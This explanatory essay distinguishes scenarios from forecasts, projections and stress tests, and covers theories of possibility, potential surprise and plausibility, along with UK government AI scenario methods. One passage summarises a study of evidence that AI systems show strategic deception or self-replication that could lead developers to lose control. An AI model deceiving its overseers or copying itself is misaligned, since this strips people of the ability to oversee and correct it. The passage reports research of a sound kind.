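# Scenarios of Gradual Disruption: How They Differ from Forecasts and How to Use Them

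## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold from stated assumptions, offered without the claim that it will. Companies, governments, central banks and climate researchers write scenarios when they have to plan for conditions that nobody can predict with confidence. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely something is to happen, and anyone can later check it against the outcome. The two can look alike because both may describe events with dates and numbers.

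The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario in its *Annex I Glossary* as an account of one plausible course the future could take. The account starts from assumptions about what drives change, such as prices and the pace of new technology, and these assumptions must not contradict one another. The glossary adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Projections and stress tests are easily confused with both scenarios and forecasts. The differences are easiest to see when all four concern the same thing, such as the number of people in the United States who do office work in 2030.

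### Four sentences about office work

One possible forecast is that the United States will have fewer than 12 million full-time office and administrative support workers in 2030. It is wrong if the 2030 count is 12 million or more. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, provides a suitable count, with 12.17 million for 2024 and 12.81 million for 2025. Many forecasters would attach a probability, and someone who gave this forecast a 70 percent chance isn't wrong merely because the count turns out higher. Judging whether such a forecaster's probabilities deserve trust takes a long record, to see whether events given a 70 percent chance happen about seven times in ten.

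A projection is the result a model gives if stated conditions hold, with no claim that they will hold. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in *Employment Projections* (2026) that office and administrative support occupations would lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, a fall of 4.0 percent. The Bureau gives no figure for 2030, but an even decline would come to about 2 percent by then. The projection for 2030 would then read: *If technology advances at its historical pace and the economy is at full employment, the United States will have about 2 percent fewer office jobs in 2030 than in 2025.* This projection is wrong if the conditions hold and the number of jobs changes by some other amount. If AI advances much faster than past technology did, the first condition fails, and the number of office jobs in 2030 can't show whether the projection was right.

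A projection is hard to fault because it holds only if its assumptions do, and some assumption nearly always fails. A fair test is to rerun the model with the conditions that actually occurred and see whether it gives the right answer. Readers also need to know the assumptions before they draw comfort or alarm from the result. The Bureau assumes full employment in the target year and ties the demand for labour to its supply. Its method therefore cannot show an overall shortage of jobs, so its figures are not evidence that AI will not cause mass unemployment.

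The Bureau states that its projections "are not intended to be a forecast". One day after their release, Axios wrote in *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) that the Bureau "forecasts" job losses. The Bureau doesn't use these terms strictly either, and in its technical note it calls the projections "a potential scenario" for the economy.

Climate researchers separate the terms more carefully. The California Public Utilities Commission's *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, which takes its wording from the IPCC, defines a climate prediction as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, and a climate projection as the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of future emissions. In this usage, the scenario is the model's input and the projection is its output. A projection of three degrees of warming can therefore be physically sound even if the emissions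 it assumes never occur.

A stress test combines a scenario and a forecast. The tester picks a severe hypothetical condition and works out whether an institution would survive it. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications* describe how the US central bank estimates the losses, revenues, expenses and remaining capital of large banks under hypothetical recessions, and uses the results in part to set how much capital those banks must hold. According to the Federal Reserve's (2026) background document, supervisory models project these results from the scenario and the financial data that banks report. For the 2026 test of 32 banks, the Federal Reserve (2026) used a hypothetical severe global recession in which US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10 percent, and warned against reading the scenarios as predictions.

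For office work, a stress test might produce this result (the figures are invented): *If a third of office jobs disappeared by 2030, the state unemployment insurance funds would run out of money within a year.* This claim is wrong if the funds would last longer under that loss, but the low probability of such a loss doesn't make it wrong. A stress test can be correct but useless if the tester chose too mild a shock or examined the wrong institution.

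The scenario takes longer to state because it has to give a course of events: *Firms stop replacing clerks who leave, software takes over their scheduling and invoicing, the entry-level posts go first, and by 2030 many offices have few people left who could do the work without the software.* Higher office employment in 2030 than today would not make this scenario wrong, since its author never claimed that the events would happen. It fails if its parts contradict each other, or if present knowledge rules out one of its steps. For example, if it said that firms replace clerks purely to save money but also assumed that the software costs more than the clerks' wages, it would fail whatever happens by 2030. A scenario that avoids these failures can still have better or worse support for its assumptions and causal steps, and scenario writers usually use "plausibility" to mean how good that support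 is.

The sentence "A third of office jobs disappear by 2030" could be a forecast, the opening condition of a stress test, a line in a scenario or the output of a model, depending on what its author is claiming. A forecaster claims that the outcome will happen or has a certain probability, a modeller that the result follows from the conditions, and a scenario writer that the story is coherent and fits what people know.

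### Definitions and types

Writers on scenario planning have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) searched a library of books, reports and articles going back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They found 405 references, 77 of which contained usable definitions. They counted the words in these definitions and grouped the most frequent ones. "Future" was the most common, with 85 uses, followed by "description", "possible", "plausible" and "story".

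Spaniol and Rowland assembled a six-part definition from the groups. A scenario is about the future; it concerns external circumstances, which its users mostly do not control; it is possible and plausible; it is a narrative; it belongs to a set; and the scenarios in that set differ in ways that matter. Spaniol and Rowland conclude that the supposed confusion is largely a myth.

Spaniol and Rowland's method supports a narrower conclusion, because a word count shows which words recur, but not whether the people who used them agreed. Most of the definitions came from one school, Intuitive Logics, which treats plausibility as its measure of rigour, while other schools build on preferred or probable futures. The synthesis also can't show how scenarios differ from forecasts, because Spaniol and Rowland deleted every negative definition before the analysis. This was sensible, since keeping phrases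 such as "different from forecasts" would have counted "forecasts" as part of what a scenario is. But it also removed a contrast that many practitioners insist on.

The requirement that scenarios come in a set is also stricter than common usage. The UK government's AI scenarios meet it, but many accounts of slow social harm are single stories, which the composite definition would exclude. It seems more useful to call such a story a scenario and note that it lacks an alternative that starts from the same present and ends somewhere else.

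*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer, Dreborg and colleagues, 2006) sorts scenarios by the question a user wants answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a specific target. FoAM's *scenario methods* lists the paper's names for these categories (predictive, explorative and normative) and the two types within each. The scheme applies to office work as follows:

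| Question | Type | Example for office work |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | Forecast | The most likely number of office jobs in 2030 |
| | What-if | The number of office jobs if software prices halve |
| What can happen? | External | How office work could change through forces that a trade union does not control |
| | Strategic | What could follow if the union accepts automation, or resists it |
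| How can a target be reached? | Preserving | Keeping clerks employed through retraining within the present system |
| | Transforming | Securing their incomes when the present system can no longer do so |

Most scenarios of slow social harm describe what can happen. They are external when the reader can only prepare for the harm, and strategic when they are meant to show what follows if the reader does nothing.

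The first two rows of the table conflict with the distinction between scenario and forecast, as Börjeson and colleagues knew. They chose a broad concept of scenario that covers predictive work because many practitioners use the word that way, but they acknowledge that early scenario writers would have rejected this usage. People who study the future still disagree about it. Goeminne and Mutombo note in *The field of scenarios* that scenario writers often shun attempts to forecast what is probable. *Climate Change Scenarios* takes the stricter view, describing scenarios as possible, plausible and internally consistent but "not necessarily probable".

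Some authors go further than Börjeson and colleagues and call their single best guess a "scenario". One example is AI 2027, a detailed narrative from 2025 about the arrival of superhuman AI. Unlike a scenario in the strict sense, a best guess written as a story is a claim about what will probably happen, and it is fair to hold its author to that claim. If the author says that events will probably go roughly as described, the work is a best guess, even if it is called a scenario.

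### From RAND to Shell

The word "scenario" came from the theatre and the cinema. Herman Kahn, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, from 1948 to 1961, wrote hypothetical accounts of how a nuclear war might start and escalate. Spaniol and Rowland retell a story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested calling them scenarios, a term Hollywood had by then replaced with "screenplay". Kahn reportedly liked the word because it emphasised making a story rather than forecasting.

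No one had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so Kahn had no record from which to estimate how one would go. He used scenarios because he could still ask how each side might respond to the other's decisions. In a 1967 book, he and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events meant to draw attention to causal processes and decision points, which a sequence can do even if it never happens.

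Companies took up the method in the following years, and Royal Dutch Shell became the best-known case. Pierre Wack, who led the work there, was at Shell from 1971 to 1982, according to Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*. Wack wanted scenarios to lead managers to question their model of reality and change it where necessary. In the early 1970s, most managers assumed that oil supply would grow smoothly to meet demand at a stable price.

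Wack's group looked at oil production from the exporting countries' point of view. Some of their governments already earned more from oil than they could usefully spend, so they had reason to leave it in the ground. The planners therefore developed a scenario in which exporters held back production and the price rose steeply, and they presented it to Shell's management before the shock of 1973. They understood why exporters might restrict supply, but did not foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 or the embargo that came with it.

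Shell's planners did not predict the price jump, though the episode is often told that way. They had also described futures in which the price did not jump, and a set of scenarios that covers several outcomes will often contain one that resembles what happens. The scenario could, however, help managers understand the shock when it came, so that they did not mistake it for a passing disturbance. How much Shell gained from this is hard to establish, because most of the evidence is anecdotal and comes from Shell.

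### Deep uncertainty

Kahn and Wack both worked under what decision theorists now call deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the full list of outcomes. Roulette involves none, since every player knows the possible results and the odds. Tomorrow's weather involves little, because forecasters can check their models against thousands of earlier days.

Office work over the next decade is different. One economist may expect AI to replace clerks, so that employment falls as the software improves. Another may expect employment to hold up because cheaper office work increases demand for it. Past data can be compatible with both views, yet they give different probabilities for employment in 2030. There may also be outcomes that neither economist has considered. For example, people might keep their jobs while software takes over the judgement those jobs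 used to require, and job counts would not show the change.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has the same problem. It explains that if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, output would be higher but its employment projections would not change. Unequal gains would shift jobs between industries. The Bureau's methods could capture this, but it has no data to estimate the differences. It therefore keeps technological progress in line with history and calls any other adjustment highly speculative. This is a defensible choice for an agency whose figures guide students and state workforce agencies, but it leaves very fast progress unexamined. The Bureau says its methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results in that case. A scenario can examine it, but without the support of historical data.

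Under deep uncertainty, people can still name a probability, but there is no agreed way to derive one, so two competent people can give very different figures and neither can show that the other is wrong. An outcome can still matter when its probability is deeply uncertain. The IPCC's *Annex VII* includes outcomes whose probability is not well known in its category of low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes. The IPCC considers these outcomes when their consequences would be very large, even if they are not the most likely.

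### Why gradual disruption resists forecasting

Gradual disruption is social harm that builds up over years through many small changes, with no single event that marks its start. One hypothesized example is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. Such harms are hard to forecast because no event on a specific date shows whether a forecast was right, few past cases are comparable, and the people affected respond as the harm develops.

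A forecaster needs a question that some event will settle, such as "Will US unemployment reach 10 percent before 2030?" To bet on "Will people have lost control of the economy by 2040?", both sides would first have to agree on something measurable to stand in for loss of control, and that measure might not track the harm. Office employment, for example, could fall because clerks moved to better jobs, or hold steady while workers had less of substance to do.

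Even a good stand-in for the missing event may show little for a long time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that office and administrative support occupations as a whole will lose an average of about 75,000 jobs a year. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects that general office clerks will go from 2.60 million to 2.44 million over the decade, a loss of about 16,000 a year. The FRED series of full-time office workers fell by about 290,000 in 2023 and about 350,000 in 2024, then rose by about 640,000 in 2025. The series covers a narrower group than the projection, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but fluctuations several times as large as the projected decline could hide it for years.

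A shortage of comparable past cases adds to the difficulty. Forecasters commonly begin with a base rate, the frequency with which similar things have happened before. Economists can compare a number of past recessions, but it is unclear which cases are similar to the slow replacement of human judgement across a whole economy. The Bureau observes that technology has tended to change occupations gradually, because employers and workers need time to fit it into their practices. This is evidence against a sudden collapse of office employment. It is weaker evidence of where a gradual change ends, especially if the new technology differs from the old in the respect that matters.

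People also respond to change, and a slow change gives them years to do so. Clerks retrain or organise, voters demand new laws, and school-leavers who read that office jobs are declining choose other trades. These responses may limit the harm or add to it, as when each firm automates because its competitors have. The LTER Network, a group of long-term ecological research programmes, says that forecasting how landscapes will change may be impossible even where scientists understand the natural dynamics well, because no one can predict what people will do. Climate researchers can put human choices into a scenario and use physics to calculate the rest. But in gradual disruption, human choices make up most of the process, so a well-tested model can calculate little of it.

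## What does it mean to call a slow harm possible or plausible?

When well-tested models can calculate little of a process, a scenario writer can claim only that the events could happen. In the clerk scenario, for example, software takes over office work until few people could do that work without it. A reader who agrees that this could happen may mean only that the story doesn't contradict itself, or may mean that a labour ministry ought to plan for it.

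### Kinds of possibility

An event is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. It is logically possible that every clerk in the country forgets how to write an invoice on the same night, but human memory doesn't work that way. An event is epistemically possible if present knowledge does not rule it out.

A claim can be physically possible without being epistemically possible, and vice versa. The laws of nature would have allowed 20 million Americans to do full-time office work in 2024, but it is not epistemically possible that they did, because the official figure was 12.17 million. A physically impossible battery may be epistemically possible for an investor who knows no chemistry and so cannot rule it out. Roussos, in *Philosophy of Science Higher Seminar*, also separates whether a claim is possible from whether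 a body of evidence supports it. A story can be possible in all of these senses without any evidence in its favour.

Almost any arrangement of jobs, wages and offices is physically possible, so disputes about slow social harms are mostly about epistemic possibility and how much someone has to show before claiming it. Katzav (2023) surveys philosophers' answers in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*. On the loosest accounts, a claim is possible as long as nobody knows it to be false. Some philosophers also require that no practicable investigation would show it to be false. Others require evidence in its favour, though several of them accept almost any evidence, however weak. *Empiricist possibility* (2022) gives another evidence-based account, which defines the possible as what our evidence positively allows.

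Under the loosest standard, the less people know, the more they have to count as possible. Katzav's *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* gives the example of a six-year-old who plays Minecraft, a building game, on a computer with no internet connection. For all the child knows, a neighbour of the same age hacks into the child's world at night, while the computer is off, and improves its graphics, which go back to normal whenever one of the family enters that world. The child can't exclude this or many similar stories, but would be foolish to plan around them. By the same standard, someone who knows nothing about labour markets would have to accept more disasters as possible than an economist would. *Philosophical reflections on climate model projections* (2012) warns, in connection with worst-case scenarios, that people who never check whether their possibilities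 are real will sometimes exaggerate their uncertainty.

### Possibilities shown, stated and refuted

Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has developed a stricter way to predict what is possible when nobody can reliably predict what is probable. In *What's the worst case?* (2010), he argued that the traditional terms lead to a dilemma and that forecasters need to distinguish several types of possibility. If planners call an outcome possible only after showing that it fits what they know, they may leave out the worst outcomes, but if they include everything they have not refuted, their list will be endless.

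For Betz, a hypothesis is possible if it is consistent with background knowledge. Any outcome that someone can coherently describe starts out as a conceptual possibility. It becomes a verified possibility when an analyst shows that it is consistent with background knowledge, and a falsified one when an analyst shows that it conflicts with that knowledge. Many outcomes remain neither verified nor falsified. Betz's *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016) explains that verifying a possibility shows only that the hypothesis is consistent with background knowledge, whereas falsifying one shows that the hypothesis itself is false.

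It is a mistake to treat an outcome as refuted when it has only been stated, and neither shown to be possible nor ruled out. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, criticises the IPCC's 2001 report for this mistake. The IPCC based its range of future sea levels only on climate model simulations, although it was clear that the models left out a key mechanism, the melting of the polar ice sheets. The range therefore excluded higher levels that nobody had shown to be possible but nobody had ruled out. The IPCC has since added upper bounds on sea-level rise to its model results.

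Refuting every version of a danger that anyone has described doesn't show that the danger is impossible. Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating, some people worried that it might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. A safety group replied that there was no consistent physical account in which such black holes would be stable and absorb matter. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but he rejects the inference that the danger is impossible, because there may be a consistent account that nobody has yet formulated.

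The steps in a scenario can each be possible and still contradict one another. Suppose clerks get out of practice because their software is so reliable, but the software also breaks down constantly. Making the breakdowns rare and long removes the contradiction, but it also changes the harm from a steady nuisance to an occasional emergency, so readers should look for different evidence.

### Real possibilities

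Betz's standard is hard to meet. A model simulation verifies that an outcome is possible only if the model's assumptions and inputs are together consistent with what scientists know, but climate, energy and economic models all contain assumptions that their builders know to be false. Katzav objects that this standard would prevent scientists from giving any advice about possibilities. Even the most extensive study uses only part of the relevant evidence, so nobody can test a climate prediction against everything that scientists know.

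Katzav's own definition requires less. A claim is epistemically possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with knowledge that at least approximately captures "the basic way things are" in its domain, meaning the domain's circumstances and its laws or mechanisms. Establishing a possibility means showing that circumstances like the actual ones could bring the event about through mechanisms like the actual ones. He wants such judgements to track real possibilities, which are potentialities of the world that do not depend on what anyone knows.

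Betz doubts that calling a possibility "real" adds anything one can check. In his view, calling an event really possible only means that it is epistemically possible and that one's knowledge is complete in the relevant respect. Katzav defends the idea by analogy with probability. A forecaster's 50 percent is only a degree of belief, but it is worth acting on to the extent that such events happen about half the time. Likewise, a judgement of possibility guides action well only if the event has the potential to occur. Both accept that people have to work from what they know. In practice they disagree about how much of that knowledge an analyst must check, and Katzav's answer has the advantage that an analyst could actually do the checking it requires.

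Research on whether carbon dioxide emissions would delay the next ice age illustrates Katzav's standard. Some researchers suspected that they would, but in the 1970s and 1980s their estimates of the delay came from very simple models. Katzav thinks it would have been unwise to take any particular figure seriously then. Scientists accepted the delay as possible only when it began to appear in models that represented the climate system, though crudely, in three dimensions and over time.

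Katzav's other case is the collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs. Floating ice shelves hold back some of Antarctica's ice, and losing them could expose cliffs so tall that they collapse under their own weight, exposing more cliffs behind them. In 2016, DeConto and Pollard used an ice-sheet model to support the hypothesis that Antarctica could raise sea levels by more than a metre by 2100, partly through this mechanism. Katzav holds that a substantial contribution from cliff collapse by then is not yet known to be a real potentiality of the climate system, because the evidence is limited and conflicting.

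### What evidence moves a slow harm

We can't derive the mechanisms of a slow social harm from physics, so the clerk scenario needs separate evidence for each one.

Imagine that researchers follow billing clerks in fifty hospitals for five years after the hospitals install such software, then switch the software off for a day. If most of the clerks can no longer prepare a bill, the researchers have shown that skills can fade in this way within one organisation. On Katzav's standard, that part of the scenario is then a real possibility. The national version is still only a stated possibility, because a hospital in trouble might borrow staff from another, call back retired clerks or pay a contractor.

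Evidence about these remedies could change how plausible the national harm is. A survey might find that the contractors use the same software and have let their own experienced staff go. One firm can dismiss its clerks and rely on outside help in an emergency, but firms can't all do so at once. Studies of single firms can therefore understate a gradual harm. They can also overstate it, since a shortage too small to matter to one employer may lead colleges to train more people once it is widespread.

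Refuting a scenario is harder. If researchers found that clerks in long-automated offices could still do the work by hand as well as anyone, they would have refuted this version of the scenario. Someone could reply that the clerks have kept their skills but lost the authority to overrule the software, but that is a new hypothesis, which the finding doesn't test. "People gradually lose influence" covers so many versions that no study could refute them all, just as no finite list of refuted accounts could rule out every dangerous black hole. This is not evidence for the claim. To make the harm refutable, a scenario writer has to name the skill or power that people lose and explain why the usual remedies fail.

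### Potential surprise

Betz's classes treat two open outcomes alike even if one would astonish everyone and the other would surprise nobody. The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed a scale for this difference, which Derbyshire explains in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*. A person imagines that an outcome has occurred and asks how surprised she would be if she still saw the world as she does now. Zero means the outcome seems perfectly possible, and the maximum means it seems impossible.

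Shackle designed the scale for what he called crucial decisions, which people can't repeat under the same conditions because making them changes those conditions. Derbyshire gives the example of a government that develops a new weapon, which leads its enemies to develop their own. Letting a skill die out could also be a crucial decision, although people may not notice they have made it.

Degrees of surprise, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to a fixed total. If someone has given three outcomes a probability of one third each and then thinks of a fourth, she has to take some probability away from the others to give it any. On Shackle's scale, she can rate the fourth outcome unsurprising without changing her ratings of the other three. This suits people who expect their list of outcomes to be incomplete. Planners at Shell noticed the resemblance to their own work, and Shackle wrote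 to Michael Jefferson, then Shell's chief economist, of an "essential unity" between the two.

Possibility theory, a branch of mathematics, gives a similar idea precise rules. Each outcome *x* receives a degree of possibility π(*x*) between 0 and 1, and at least one outcome must receive 1. The possibility of an event *A* is the highest degree among the outcomes that make it up. Its necessity is one minus the possibility that *A* does not happen:

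Π(*A*) = max π(*x*), for all outcomes *x* in *A*

N(*A*) = 1 − Π(not *A*)

Suppose the clerk story can end in three ways. In *adaptation*, people retrain and offices keep enough skill to cope with failures. In *slow erosion*, offices gradually lose the ability to work without the software. In *collapse*, a long software failure halts administration. The numbers in the table are invented. Surprise is one minus possibility, and the last column gives the values we would assign if we discovered that retraining doesn't work.

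| Outcome | Possibility | Surprise | Possibility after the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Slow erosion | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Collapse | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Slow erosion and collapse both count as harm, so the possibility of harm is the larger of 0.7 and 0.2, which is 0.7. Its necessity is one minus the possibility of adaptation, or 1 − 1 = 0. Harm would be only mildly surprising, but nothing known makes it hard to avoid.

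After the discovery, adaptation would be fairly surprising. Some outcome must have possibility 1, so the possibility of slow erosion rises to 1. The possibility of harm is now 1, and its necessity is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Evidence that a harm could happen can raise its possibility to 1 while leaving its necessity at zero. To raise the necessity, someone has to show that the ways of avoiding the harm would be surprising. People who write gloomy scenarios often spend most of their effort on how the harm could happen and little on how it could be avoided. In this theory, such work can establish only that the harm is possible.

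The theory takes a maximum where probability theory takes a sum, so extra detail doesn't inflate the result. If a scenario writer splits slow erosion into ten variants, the highest with a possibility of 0.7, the possibility of harm stays at 0.7. Katzav sees this rule as an advantage when many climate models agree, since the models may share a flaw, and their agreement then adds no support. But independent routes don't raise the result either. A harm that could come about in twenty unrelated ways scores no higher than it would if only the most possible of them existed, which is a serious drawback when the worry is that many small changes add up.

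Dethier (2023), in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*, argues that a false assumption doesn't by itself make a model unreliable. He also argues that models provide evidence about the actual world, so treating their results as mere possibilities gives a less accurate picture. Katzav replies that he doesn't object to simplification, but that scientists often can't tell what a model's past successes imply for its predictions. This reply is even stronger for models of slow social harm, which have few past successes.

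### What makes a scenario plausible

Scenario planners seldom use Shackle's scale. They usually ask whether a scenario is plausible, but they disagree about what that means. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) reviews several accounts. Connell and Keane call a scenario plausible if it is conceptually consistent with past events. By that standard, the clerk scenario becomes more plausible with every earlier trade that lost much of its work to machines, while an unprecedented harm can gain very little plausibility. Urueña counts everything probable as plausible, along with some things that are not probable. Glette-Iversen and colleagues treat plausibility as a combination of how likely something is and how good the knowledge behind that judgement is.

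Some scenario planners reject the choice between plausibility and probability. They think it has divided the field into schools for no good reason, and they recommend combining the two concepts in various ways. Planners can then suit the method to the problem, but readers of a particular report still need to be told what "plausible" means in it.

The most explicit recent definition of plausibility comes from *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), which examined 19 studies of whether AI systems have properties that could lead their developers to lose control of them, such as strategic deception or the ability to copy themselves. The paper rates plausibility by the quality and direction of the evidence, and states that the rating is not an estimate of probability. Good evidence makes a property highly plausible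 or highly implausible, depending on its direction. Weaker evidence makes it weakly plausible or weakly implausible, and very weak evidence leaves it speculative in either case.

Three of the researchers independently rated the quality of each study by asking whether it measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. A study that failed on any of these counted as speculative. No property reached "highly plausible". Six of the eight were weakly plausible. Autonomous replication was speculative because the only two studies conflicted, and situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) was weakly implausible.

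In this scheme, "weakly plausible" means that some evidence supports the claim but that the evidence has serious gaps. Readers can easily mistake it for "unlikely". The evidence also comes from systems available up to mid-2025, which is a limitation in a fast-moving field. As Uuk and colleagues acknowledge, a study with a positive result in an artificial setting can receive the same "speculative" label as a study that found nothing.

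Their ratings concentrate on systems that actively resist human control. They don't cover gradual disempowerment, because they exclude what the *International AI Safety Report* calls passive loss of control, in which competition or trust leads people to hand over decisions until those decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. One could still apply their questions to a slow harm. A critic of the invented hospital study would ask whether the test measured skill or only speed, whether billing represents clerical judgement as a whole, and whether fifty hospitals over five years can represent an economy over twenty. The evidence for slow harms will usually be weakest on the last question, since nobody can run a twenty-year experiment on an economy.

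### Is plausibility just unstated probability?

A sceptic may suspect that planners who call one scenario more plausible than another just think it more likely and don't want to give a number that could prove wrong. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues. In a standard form of scenario planning, participants choose the highest and lowest values they find plausible for each uncertain quantity. The method relies on the word "plausible" to get people to think beyond what is probable.

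In one study, participants chose high and low values for outcomes related to either the coronavirus pandemic or the housing market in the United Kingdom. Some gave extreme values that were still "probable", some gave extreme values that were still "plausible", and others gave values that were "surprising". The "probable" and "plausible" values did not differ significantly, while the "surprising" values were more extreme. A follow-up analysis showed that participants understood "probable" and "plausible" in similar ways.

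This is a problem for planners who count on the word to widen people's thinking. Derbyshire and colleagues suggest asking for surprising values instead, which is close to Shackle's idea. But a more extreme number isn't necessarily better, and the experiment could not show whether the surprising values were possible in Betz's or Katzav's sense. It also doesn't show that the two concepts are the same, because people can use two words interchangeably even when the difference matters, as many do with "weight" and "mass", which physicists need to keep separate.

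A better reason to keep the concepts apart is that the same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, by Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, uses an example from Gärdenfors and Sahlin in which Miss Julie considers bets on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match well and expects it to be very close. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that a professional is playing an amateur, but not which is which. She may give each player a 50 percent chance in all three matches but be willing to bet only on the first. The economist John Maynard Keynes used the term evidential weight for the amount of evidence behind a probability, and Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde want scenario planners to use the concept.

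The sceptic can accept all of this, because Miss Julie does have a probability for each match and only needs to report how much evidence supports it as well. Glette-Iversen and colleagues propose roughly that, so their notion of plausibility includes a probability. Plausibility as Uuk and colleagues define it is harder to reduce to probability. If all the studies are poor, "offices will lose the ability to work without software" and "offices will keep that ability" can both be speculative, whereas the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to one.

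The sceptic might then read a possibility of 0.7 as a range, "a probability of at most 70 percent". Mathematicians use possibility theory this way. Katzav examines a study by Le Cozannet and colleagues that applied the idea to sea levels in 2100. The IPCC had judged a rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres at least 66 percent likely under very high emissions. The study gave this range a possibility of 1, and levels outside it a possibility of 0.34 or less. Katzav objects that anyone who accepts "up to 34 percent" must be ready to accept 34 percent, and no coastal planner could ignore a chance of one in three. The levels outside the range would then be fully possible too.

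A lower ceiling would not solve the problem. Katzav points out that scientists can assign a low probability to a supervolcanic eruption before 2100 because they know such eruptions are rare. They can't do the same for a large contribution to sea-level rise from collapsing ice cliffs, because they don't yet know whether the collapses could contribute that much. Giving both a probability of 1 percent would hide this difference in what scientists know.

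The objection therefore succeeds against a report that calls a scenario plausible without defining the word, because many readers will take it to mean "fairly likely" and the author may mean this too. It is much weaker against a report that defines plausibility by evidence and shows how each step meets the definition. Whether such a report should also give a probability is a separate question. In the clerks' case, "there is a 5 percent chance that offices lose the ability to work without software" and "nobody has yet shown that this could happen on a national scale" describe different states of knowledge. A ministry that hears the 5 percent figure can weigh it against the cost of keeping some staff practised in working without software. If nobody has shown that the harm could happen, the ministry may do better to pay for the hospital study.

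## How is a set of scenarios built?

The ministry would learn more about one scenario from the hospital study, but it also has to plan for futures in which clerks keep their skills or AI stops improving. Planners therefore usually build several scenarios together. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios for British policymakers, is a good example because the office explains how it made them. It updates a 2023 set made with a simpler version of the method.

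### From 27 uncertainties to 32 combinations

The Government Office for Science wrote its 2023 scenarios quickly, for the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit that November, and consulted more than 70 experts. The method chapter of its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) has four stages. First, the office looked for factors that were both important to the future of AI and highly uncertain. It found 27, including whether AI systems would improve themselves, how much investment they would attract and how much conflict there would be in the world, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics.

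Second, it drew an axis for each uncertainty, with an extreme but plausible outcome for 2030 at each end. The capability axis, for example, runs from AI systems that only respond to requests, under human oversight, to systems that set their own goals and improve themselves. The office called this an "unrealistically binary simplification", but choosing one end of each of the five axes reduces the possible futures to 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

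The office did not give an axis to developments that experts were fairly sure of, such as AI models becoming more capable over the next few years and AI making disinformation worse. Instead, it assumed that these changes were present to some extent in the background of every scenario.

### Striking out combinations

In the third stage, the office reduced the 32 combinations to 13, mainly through morphological analysis, a method for finding which values of several variables can occur together. The analyst compares each value of one variable with each value of the others, strikes out the pairs that can't coexist, and then removes every combination that contains one of those pairs.

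In an invented example, one axis is how much office work firms give to software, and the other is how many clerks the software replaces.

| | Software replaces few clerks | Software replaces most clerks |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms give software little office work** | Coherent: offices carry on much as before | Incoherent: struck out |
| **Firms give software most office work** | Coherent: clerks supervise the software and take on new tasks | Coherent: firms need few clerks |

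The top right cell is contradictory, because software can't replace most clerks without doing their work. If the second axis were "how many clerks lose their jobs", the cell would be consistent, since a recession could put clerks out of work without any software. Analysts therefore have to define the ends of each axis precisely before they judge whether each pair is consistent.

With only these two axes, the strike leaves three of the four combinations. If they were two of five axes, it would remove eight of 32 combinations, because the other three axes have 2³ = 8 arrangements. Five axes give 40 pairs of outcomes to judge, which is more than the number of combinations, but a pair is much easier to judge than a combination of five outcomes.

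Checking values in pairs can miss contradictions that appear only when three are combined. Suppose the number of invoices stays the same, checking an invoice written by software takes clerks as long as writing one themselves, and firms get by with a tenth of their clerks. Any two of these can be true together. For instance, firms could manage with few clerks despite slow checking if the number of invoices fell sharply. But all three can't be true unless someone other than the clerks does the checking.

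The office removed combinations that were incoherent or "particularly implausible". It called a scenario plausible if the experts it spoke to generally felt that it could happen. In Betz's terms, a contradiction refutes a combination, but an expert's judgment that it is implausible does not. Removing implausible combinations is a reasonable way to shorten a list, but it makes harms with no precedent more likely to be left out.

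Experts then voted on the 13 to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough. The other eight had also passed the tests, so leaving them out doesn't count as evidence against them. The office also deliberately excluded any scenario that was mostly benign, partly because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action. Readers therefore can't infer that the future will probably be troubling just because all five scenarios are.

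In the fourth stage, the office turned each combination into a story. To do this, it had to consider how the world could get from the present to the chosen outcomes by 2030, which the combination alone doesn't show.

### What changed in 2026

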